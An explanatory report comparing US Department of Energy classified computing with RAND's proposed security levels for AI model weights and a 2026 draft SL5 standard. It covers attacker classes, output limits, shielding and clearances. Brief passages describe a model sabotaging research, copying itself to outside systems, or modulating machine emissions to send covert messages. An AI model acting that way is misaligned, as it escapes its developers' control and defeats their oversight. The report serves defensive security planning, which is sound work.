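# US Department of Energy Classified Computing and the Security Levels Proposed for AI Model Weights

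## Model weights, classified information and the agencies involved

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them has the model. In 2024 RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, proposed five security levels for protecting the weights of the most advanced models. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has long experience keeping secrets from such states, because it is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons designs and the classified supercomputers used to work on them. Government laboratories now train their own AI models and bring in commercial ones, so it is of some practical importance whether one of DOE's classified environments could meet RAND's highest level, and what people would lose by using a model inside it.

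### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and a very long list of numbers used in those operations. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's output fits the training data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses "weights" to mean all the numbers learned this way. It focuses on protecting them because they result from heavy spending on data, improvements in method and, above all, computing time. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

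A thief who copies the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer cannot monitor the thief's use of the model or stop it by closing an account. A leak is also permanent. By 2024, RAND had counted one such leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

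Size is the defender's main advantage. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorize, whereas an engineer can remember an architecture, and many of her colleagues have to know it anyway. Copying a two-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits, takes about four and a half hours over a link that carries a gigabit per second. If the only way out carries a megabit per second, copying takes about six months, and a defender has that long to notice. This limit need not interfere with ordinary use, since most users need only the model's answers, not its weights.

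The size of model weights hinders theft over a network much more than theft by someone who can plug in a drive and carry it out, since a pocket-sized drive holds two terabytes. Any serious plan to protect weights therefore has to cover building access, portable drives and employees as well as software, and DOE has decades of experience with the first three.

### The department, NNSA and the laboratories

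DOE's work runs from particle physics to nuclear warheads. It supports 17 national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics' *DOE National Laboratories*, and contractors operate most of them. The arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during World War II. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) explains that the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material and still draw on the skills of universities and industry, so it owned the sites and had others run them. Contractors are also exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* links this flexibility to the difficulty of recruiting technical talent into government.

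DOE's internal rules, called orders, bind federal staff directly but bind a laboratory only through its contract. For example, DOE approved a new general security order on August 5, 2026, and it took effect in the contract of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, on August 18, according to the laboratory's published list of orders. The contractor runs the computers, but *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program* (Department of Energy, 2024), a DOE order, allows only an authorizing official to decide whether they are safe enough. This official must be a federal employee and is responsible for any remaining risk.

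The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside DOE, handles the nuclear weapons work. It maintains the weapons stockpile, works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies reactors and fuel to the Navy. It requested $32.80 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). NNSA oversees eight contractor-operated sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. The most important for computing are three laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia. As head of a semiautonomous agency, NNSA's administrator oversees the protection of its classified systems and may set NNSA's own policies unless the secretary of energy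 disapproves them, so a description of DOE's rules does not always apply to Los Alamos.

Some of the laboratories' computers are used for open science, while others hold classified information. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *Security Clearances* (2025), describes its setting as open and collaborative, with visitors and employees from all over the world. DOE designates all its classified systems as national security systems, which puts them under the rules of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. Only people with clearances may use these systems.

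The hardware can be similar to what AI companies buy. NNSA (2026) has announced two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos, both built on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reports full deployment dates of 2027 and 2028 and describes the platform as suited to both scientific simulation and AI.

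The laboratories already work with AI models. OpenAI planned to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have also trained a prototype language model together without pooling their data. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how each laboratory trained the model on its own data, software averaged the three sets of updated weights, and the merged set went back to each laboratory for the next round. The data had to stay at each laboratory but the weights could be shared, whereas RAND is concerned with keeping weights from leaving. These positions are compatible because the laboratories shared weights only with each other, under a written agreement, but a nuclear laboratory and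 an AI company can mean quite different things by "protect the model".

### Levels, categories and clearances

US classification assigns information a *level*, based on how much harm disclosure would do, and a *category*, based on what the information is about.

Classified information has three levels. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), information is Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage," and Confidential if the expected harm is less. DOE has since revised its nuclear classification rule, but the three levels remain.

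Restricted Data is a category of classified information based on the Atomic Energy Act. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, it covers information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Most other classified information is National Security Information, which is based on a presidential order. These categories are separate from classification levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. Secret Restricted Data is the label that appears most often in DOE's classified computing.

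Clearances follow the same double scheme. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) sets out Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances, which work much as they do elsewhere in government, and two "access authorizations" specific to the department. A Q authorization gives access to Restricted Data at every level and to everything a Top Secret clearance covers. An L authorization gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, and to other information up to Secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance but no Q authorization therefore may not read a weapons document classified as Secret Restricted Data.

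The Department of Energy states that rank, office and clearance do not by themselves give access to classified information. A clearance holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that the job in hand requires the information, and must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance. A foreign citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can get a limited authorization if no qualified American is available, but it covers only information that the government could release to that person's own country. For an AI developer with an international research staff, the citizenship rule alone would decide who could work on its model.

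Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments, usually to protect the source or method behind it. TS/SCI means a Top Secret clearance plus admission to one or more compartments. Intelligence Community systems at DOE sites have a different authorizing official from other DOE systems, the director of DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence.

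A special access program restricts access further, to people on its own list, and can impose safeguards beyond those normal for information at the same classification level.

### Five kinds of environment

These distinctions give five kinds of computing environment, which the table sets out from the most open to the most closed.

| Environment | What it holds | Who may use it | Where the main rules come from |
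|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | Research meant for publication | Staff and outside researchers, including approved foreign nationals | DOE's cybersecurity order |
| Controlled unclassified | Unclassified information that law or policy restricts, such as some nuclear facility details | People with an official reason to have it | Federal regulations on controlled information; DOE's cybersecurity order |
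| Secret Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and related information at the Secret level | Holders of a Q authorization with need-to-know | Atomic Energy Act; DOE orders; rules for national security systems |
| TS/SCI | The most sensitive intelligence | Holders of a Top Secret clearance whom an agency has admitted to the compartment | Intelligence Community policy; rules for national security systems |
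| Special access | Information that a program sets apart from others at its level | People on the program's access list | Federal policy on special access programs, plus the program's own rules |

On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a Secret Restricted Data cloud with Amazon Web Services. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, an NNSA spokesperson called it the first cloud environment with enterprise authorization for this type of classified data. A system for Secret Restricted Data, the middle row, is therefore no longer necessarily a supercomputer that a laboratory bought and runs in its own building.

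Of the five, the upper ones do not form a single ranking. A Q authorization does not give anyone access to an intelligence compartment, and a TS/SCI clearance does not by itself give access to Restricted Data. A special access program can be at the Secret or Top Secret level, so the term "special access" indicates that protection has been added, but not how much or to what.

### Attackers on one scale, information on the other

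RAND based its security levels on the attackers each level is meant to stop. It sorted attackers into five classes by operational capacity, listed 38 methods of getting at weights, and asked experts how feasible each method was for each class. It then placed each defense at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it counters. By these estimates, eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so the defenses against them belong only in the upper levels.

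DOE defines its classified computing environments by the information they hold. The label "Secret" indicates how much damage disclosure would do, not how skilled an attacker the system could withstand. Two systems that both hold Secret Restricted Data may not resist the same attacker equally well, because DOE lets the heads of its component organizations tailor security controls to their own missions, threats and tolerance for risk. A private company's weights start with no classification label, so DOE's scheme does not by itself assign them a level.

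DOE does reason about attackers, most explicitly where it guards buildings and nuclear material. Under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the order added to Fermilab's contract in August, NNSA's physical protection starts from a "design-basis threat," a standing description of the adversary that a site should plan for. Other parts of DOE must work out the numbers, equipment and tactics of likely adversaries site by site. DOE also prepares a cybersecurity threat statement. If these documents were public, much of the translation between the two scales might consist of comparing DOE's adversary with RAND's. But DOE does not publish the design-basis threat, so outsiders have to reason from the protections they can see.

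The two schemes also differ in what they try to prevent. RAND covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not tampering or outages. DOE's cybersecurity order covers disruption, modification and destruction as well as disclosure, so some of DOE's security work would not count toward a level on RAND's scale. RAND also assumes a commercial model that customers expect to use online at any hour. RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate the weights, whereas a classified laboratory can disconnect its systems from the internet.

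Assigning "Secret Restricted Data" or "TS/SCI" a number on RAND's scale therefore requires a two-step argument, not a table of equivalents. The first step compares the measures DOE requires with those RAND lists for each level. The second asks whether the required measures, as people actually carry them out, would keep out the attacker that the level is meant to stop. An environment could pass the first step and fail the second, since RAND offers its lists only as estimates of the minimum. It might also lack a listed measure and still keep that attacker out by other means.

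## RAND's five security levels and what each requires

RAND calls its list of measures for each level a benchmark, and it based the benchmarks mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent members of the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations, and two insider threat specialists. The benchmarks are therefore informed judgments rather than trial results, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones.

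### From attack methods to defenses

RAND sorted 38 attack methods into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The rest are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as reaching a disconnected computer), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. RAND included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

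RAND then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-point range of the chance that a single operation succeeds, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1's protections, plus whatever specific defense the method has to overcome. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily getting them. The scores are not strict averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave comments instead of numbers.

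When RAND assigned defenses to levels, it counted an attack method as feasible for a class of attacker if the method scored above 1 for that class. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for OC3, so defenses against it begin at SL3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so the rule would put defenses aimed specifically at planted employees at SL4. RAND also adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly so that defenses would overlap and one could fail without exposing the weights.

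The cutoff is fairly generous to the defender, because a method with a score of 1 can still succeed up to 20 percent of the time. At that maximum rate, five independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds. It also suspects that the scores understate the threat, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

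### The five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by a typical operation, and the staff, time and money in the table are for that operation alone.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
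| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but already has access |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

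These figures are still current. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged. It adds a parallel scale for protecting research ideas, which people can leak in a short conversation, but keeps the 2024 levels for weights.

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The budgets understate what a state can do, because states reuse the tools they develop.

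RAND grouped criminal groups and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. The defenses only partly overlap, so SL3 includes the measures for both.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Even a system that meets the SL5 definition might therefore fail to stop some of them.

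### SL1 to SL3

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice. At SL1 a company uses multifactor login, updates its software reasonably often, logs access to sensitive assets and relies on the physical security of its cloud provider. At SL2 it also keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypts them in transit, guards its data centers and has an outside firm try to break in. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

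SL3 covers insiders, so the company has to plan for theft by its own employees. Even authorized users may not read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. Most users get narrow functions that the security team has checked. For example, a customer can send and receive text, and a researcher who wants to fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose) can send numbers through it in either direction without seeing the weights. The checks have to be thorough, because an employee could collect all the weights by repeatedly running a function that returns one at a time.

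Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights can do so on a server that limits total output, for instance to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Engineers who need complete freedom can work on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This assumes that people can take very little information out in their heads or on paper. RAND notes that many existing workflows do not fit any of these arrangements, including those that use popular software for debugging or for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally.

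RAND also limits how many people get each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code under an output limit.
- 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

Members of the public who only send questions to the model do not count toward these limits. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

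SL3 requires the physical measures of a well-run commercial data center, with some additions. Every route from a public space to the machines has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards often sweep the premises for intruders, perhaps hourly, and staff search for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly. The machines that hold the weights do not run less secure workloads and are not shared with other organizations.

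The company runs background checks on all employees, and every six months it extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The security team has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and at least one of them has dealt first-hand with attackers as capable as a state. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack it, and gives that team the system's design, its source code and an employee's credentials to test what an insider could do.

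SL3 is also the first level to require independent security layers, and it requires two. RAND defines a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This is stricter than the usual defense in depth, in which a company may count several measures as separate layers even though they depend on the same login system.

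### SL4

At SL4 the company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most important protections, because states may hold many zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a product's maker. The weights therefore sit inside what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data center, with a few defined connections to the outside. Each connection runs through specialized hardware that cannot execute arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. A further hardware limit, such as a low-bandwidth cable, restricts how fast data can leave.

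Inside the setup, the company uses confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The key to the weights never leaves that part, and only code that auditors have approved in advance can run there. RAND included this measure because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but added the words "when available." In mid-2024, the versions built into AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

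Physical security must be stricter too. Guards and digital systems must watch every route to the machines, and even two people acting together must not be able to reach them without further approval. No one may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near them. The machines may not share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. These rules stop eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which recover data from the radio emissions, power-line signals or sound that equipment leaks. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage rules, though a more specialized service might.

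RAND recommends that the company audit the source code of all the hardware in its devices, and it describes network cards and graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, as particularly large gaps. Only approved applications may run on machines with access to the weights, and popular machine learning software would probably not be approved because it depends on so many other packages. Changes to the code that controls that access are delayed at least 24 hours, so an intruder cannot propose and approve one overnight. Logs are sent over a one-way link to a separate network, where no one can edit them.

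The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state attackers. It can refuse requests from developers, product managers and the company's own leaders. The company vets its investors because an owner could press for weaker security. The company also keeps trying to steal its own weights, using automated software and people who look for new routes out. RAND adds two independent layers of security, for a total of four, because a state may be able to break several at once.

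### SL5

Under SL5, a company can store weights in two ways. One is on a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, whether a file, a drive or a printed page, and removals should be rare. Approved data must be encrypted and carried on devices that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. No more than 50 GB in total may leave per month. RAND expects companies to use this network for training and for at least the research that needs direct access to the weights.

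The other way is a new kind of device modeled on the hardware security module. Companies already use these modules to hold encryption keys, because a module can use a key without releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure. It would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning but have no function for sending the weights out. RAND considered this design far more robust than anything else in its report, though it knew of no existing example and did not resolve how such devices would share work or receive updated weights.

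RAND counts a model that another organization runs on its own premises as production use, and it expects all production use to rely on the new devices. By that reasoning, an AI company's model running at Los Alamos would need hardware that did not exist in 2024. But a company can meet the benchmark with either kind of storage, and RAND says its expectation may change with need. A laboratory whose users are all on the isolated network could therefore choose isolated storage.

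Multiple armed guards protect the area at all times, and no one works on the system alone. Staff inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. They physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, antennas and USB ports instead of switching them off in software. Staff do all work in person except where production depends on an outside connection. If someone loses a key to the weights, the data can't be recovered, because any recovery system would give attackers another way to reach it.

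SL5 also requires that a model's computing time not depend on the values of its weights, because the time it takes to compute an answer can reveal something about them. If the protected setup is not isolated, its connections must add noise and delays for the same reason. The company must also have mathematical proof that the hardware components most critical to security work as designed.

The company builds its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and it applies a similar rule to hardware. Senior officials and people with access to sensitive material receive guards and counterintelligence support, which make them harder to threaten or extort. A dedicated team tries to find zero-days in the company's system before attackers do. If the system breaks, it stays down until staff can repair it within the rules, even if plugging in an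 outside device would fix it faster.

The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight. RAND does not name the eight, so a company that has every other measure on the list would still have to argue that it has enough layers and that they are independent. An outside observer would find both claims very hard to check.

### How long copying would take under the output limits

To compare RAND's output limits, suppose a model's weights fill 1 TB at 16 bits per weight. Models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, and RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take this smaller version, which would fill 250 GB.

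RAND's example of a limit at SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model. At that rate, copying 250 GB would take five years. The SL5 cap is 50 GB a month, so copying the same amount would take five months. Taken alone, these figures would make SL5 twelve times as permissive as SL4.

But the two limits apply to different channels. The SL4 limit covers continuous communication, such as network links, and hardware enforces it regardless of what the data is. The SL5 cap covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper, and several people must approve each removal. SL5 also keeps all of SL4's rules, so the slower SL4 limit still applies to any remaining network link. If each device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, in this case 10 GB, a thief would need 25 devices and would have to get every one past the reviewers. The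 five-month figure also assumes that stolen data uses the whole allowance every month.

The comparison also depends on the size of the model. SL4's limit grows with the size of the weights, so copying takes five years whatever the size, while SL5's cap is fixed. A 4-bit copy of a 12 TB model is 3 TB, which would take five years to copy under either limit. Copying a larger model would take longer under SL5.

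Five years may be too optimistic. Many large models consist of parts that work on different inputs, and RAND warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps a quarter of the weights. It therefore recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. For the 1 TB model, that is 100 GB, which would take two years to steal under the SL4 limit and two months under the SL5 cap.

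SL3's limit on each researcher's output could still allow a large total. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output per month and that a company might issue 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 20 years to copy 250 GB, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only five months. Together, the accounts could release 600 GB a year, far more than the 10 GB that RAND's example of 1 percent per year would allow for this model. A company would have to limit the total as well, which SL4 does by covering every connection at once.

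### Government standards in the benchmarks

RAND refers to several existing government standards. SL3 requires the measures in SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication for contractors that handle controlled unclassified information. SL4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest standard baseline for cloud services sold to the federal government. It also includes two personnel programs. The program for everyone with access to the company's internal resources matches the federal insider threat policy for agencies that handle classified data. The program for people with direct access to the weights matches the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Department of Defense uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI, and RAND cites the government's technical specifications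 for the rooms where people handle such material.

Each of these is only one item in a longer list. Protection equivalent to TS/SCI, for example, is one of 17 measures that RAND's overview of SL5 adds to those of SL4. A facility could meet every TS/SCI rule and still have no monthly output cap, no proof that its key hardware works as designed, and fewer than eight independent security layers. A company also does not need a government certificate to reach a level. RAND asks for equivalent protection, says that accreditation is not necessary for the TS/SCI item, and describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

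### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted a slightly stricter benchmark, some wanted a slightly looser one, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. Above SL3, they disagreed about what is possible. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. The first view would make most of SL4 and SL5 unnecessary, and the second would mean that the SL5 benchmark does not meet its own definition. RAND's lists are a compromise between these views, which is a reason not to give any single item too much weight.

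Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The output limits also caused what RAND calls "heated debate." Supporters thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. One reason for the split may be that the limits would affect some users much more than others. Spread evenly over a year, 50 GB is about 1,600 characters of plain text per second, shared by everyone who uses that protected setup. A small research group might never notice the limit, but a popular commercial service would quickly reach it.

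Some of this disagreement reflects experts' professional backgrounds. In the 2026 study of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals, were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Experts may be divided in the same way over protecting weights, since the physical methods of attack are much the same.

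RAND (2024) judged that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its reasons mainly concern commercial use. It considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take to develop and deploy. A disconnected classified laboratory avoids the hardest part of that problem, but it would still need formally verified hardware, trustworthy suppliers for AI chips and eight independent layers.

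Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, later wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level. In 2026 a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, published a draft standard with more specific requirements for SL5.

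## The SL5 standard drafted in 2026

RAND's SL5 benchmark lists protections, but a security engineer could not give it to a builder or chip supplier as a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned part of RAND's top level into 43 draft requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together people from AI companies, government and the data center industry. The task force was founded in March 2025 and had around 40 people two months later, according to Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025). By the time of the draft, its technical track alone had 100. Contributors who agreed to be named include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

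The Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to work at SL5 today. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly in construction, hardware and staffing, such as putting up a shielded building or getting a chip redesigned. It leaves out changes a company can make within the six months, such as rewriting its access policy.

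The standard is still preliminary. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on June 4, 2026, but is still version 0.1. MATS's recruitment page for research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists the next version among the work to be done, along with a prototype data center that the task force plans to build with AI companies.

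### An overlay on the federal catalog

The requirements are written as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls for federal systems. Many controls in the catalog have blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, the "Heterogeneity" control requires a diverse set of technologies for certain components but leaves the organization to specify which components. The overlay specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and adds that each link needs at least two from different suppliers. Where the overlay gives no value, the company chooses its own.

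The 43 controls fall into ten of the catalog's families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. Ten of the controls do little more than refer to NIST's guide on supply chains. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalog for a level two below SL5. A company that met all 43 would have prepared for SL5 but not reached it, and Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well.

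The draft is designed for RAND's strongest attacker but for a different customer, mainly an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get a growing share of a model's value from using it internally rather than selling access. That makes it reasonable to cut the model off from the internet, which would be difficult under RAND's commercial model.

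Besides weights, the draft covers research ideas, software, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the answers the model produces (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). It aims to prevent tampering and outages as well as theft, so its scope is closer than RAND's to that of DOE's cybersecurity order. It also treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to that problem.

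### Weight enclaves

All of this work takes place on an isolated network. The network can join several sites, including offices, over encrypted links, but every site has to meet the full standard. The network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run or fine-tune a model or to examine how it works internally. The company itself decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to go into an enclave.

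Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. The signature lets a machine check that nobody has changed the code since its approval. Researchers may not use interactive coding tools there, so they can't try a line of code on the weights, look at the result and try another. The rest of the isolated network has looser rules. A model running in an enclave can write an experiment, which can then run outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges, before anyone has fully reviewed its code.

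Researchers have to send code into the enclaves and get answers back, so the enclaves exchange data with the surrounding network even though the draft calls them air-gapped. A hardware limit on outgoing data, like RAND's output limit, is meant to make this safe even if every other defense fails. The draft gives no figures for the limit and has companies set the rate according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect. The right threshold is still an open question.

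The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. To stay under it, a company can process results inside the enclave and send out a summary, or remove the long reasoning that some models write before an answer. It can also move a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave, but this means running more software next to the weights.

Training across several sites is much harder under the standard. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers over the limit must go on encrypted drives. Sites training one model together commonly exchange a correction for every weight, so each exchange can be about as large as the model. Under RAND's cap of 50 GB a month for removals from an isolated network, sending 1 TB once would take 20 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible,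 and offer only a speculative alternative in which sites carry updates to each other once a day.

If Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a model that needed SL5 protection the way they trained their joint prototype, they would have to carry the weights between laboratories on drives after each round under this rule.

For links between sites on the wider isolated network, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still get past the other. Both must be validated at Level 3 or above under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for encryption equipment. NSA certifies stronger devices, known as Type 1, for government agencies and their contractors. DOE laboratories could therefore have better equipment than the draft requires of a private company. Even this may not be enough, because Thiergart and colleagues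 list as unresolved whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, however many validated encryptors it has.

### Rooms, shielding and cables

Much of the physical design comes from ICD 705, the Intelligence Community's rules for rooms where people handle SCI. Any system that can reach protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling with soundproofing and intrusion sensors. It can have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

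Red Zones also need TEMPEST protection against leaked signals, and the racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding. That shielding is specified to weaken signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which reduces their power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues justify this second layer as protection against ordinary eavesdropping and against an advanced model that might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

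The draft's cable rules are stricter than the practice they borrow from. Government rules for SCI rooms require a protected distribution system, meaning hardened conduit or cable with alarms, only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires one for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. This is practical between neighboring buildings. Read literally, the requirement would also cover a San Francisco researcher's queries to a model in another state, and the draft does not explain how a company would protect that much cable.

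The draft standard lets the company's chief security officer or the site manager approve a facility, whereas a government official would accredit an SCI room. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A DOE laboratory offers more assurance on this point because its contractor cannot accept a system's risk on the government's behalf.

The Task Force has also begun to adapt ICD 705 to AI data centers. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose agenda includes a talk on "AI705", an overlay on the directive, and another on the SL5 standard.

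### Five levels in place of clearances

A company cannot grant its own employees security clearances. As RAND explains, an applicant needs a sponsoring federal agency and official duties that require classified information. An engineer who works on a private model may have neither. The draft therefore sets up a private substitute with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and assigns every job to a level based on its access to the weights and to critical systems.

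| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form; closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on outside jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval for critical operations |
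| SenL-5 | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Follow special rules for custodians of weights; accept restrictions after leaving |

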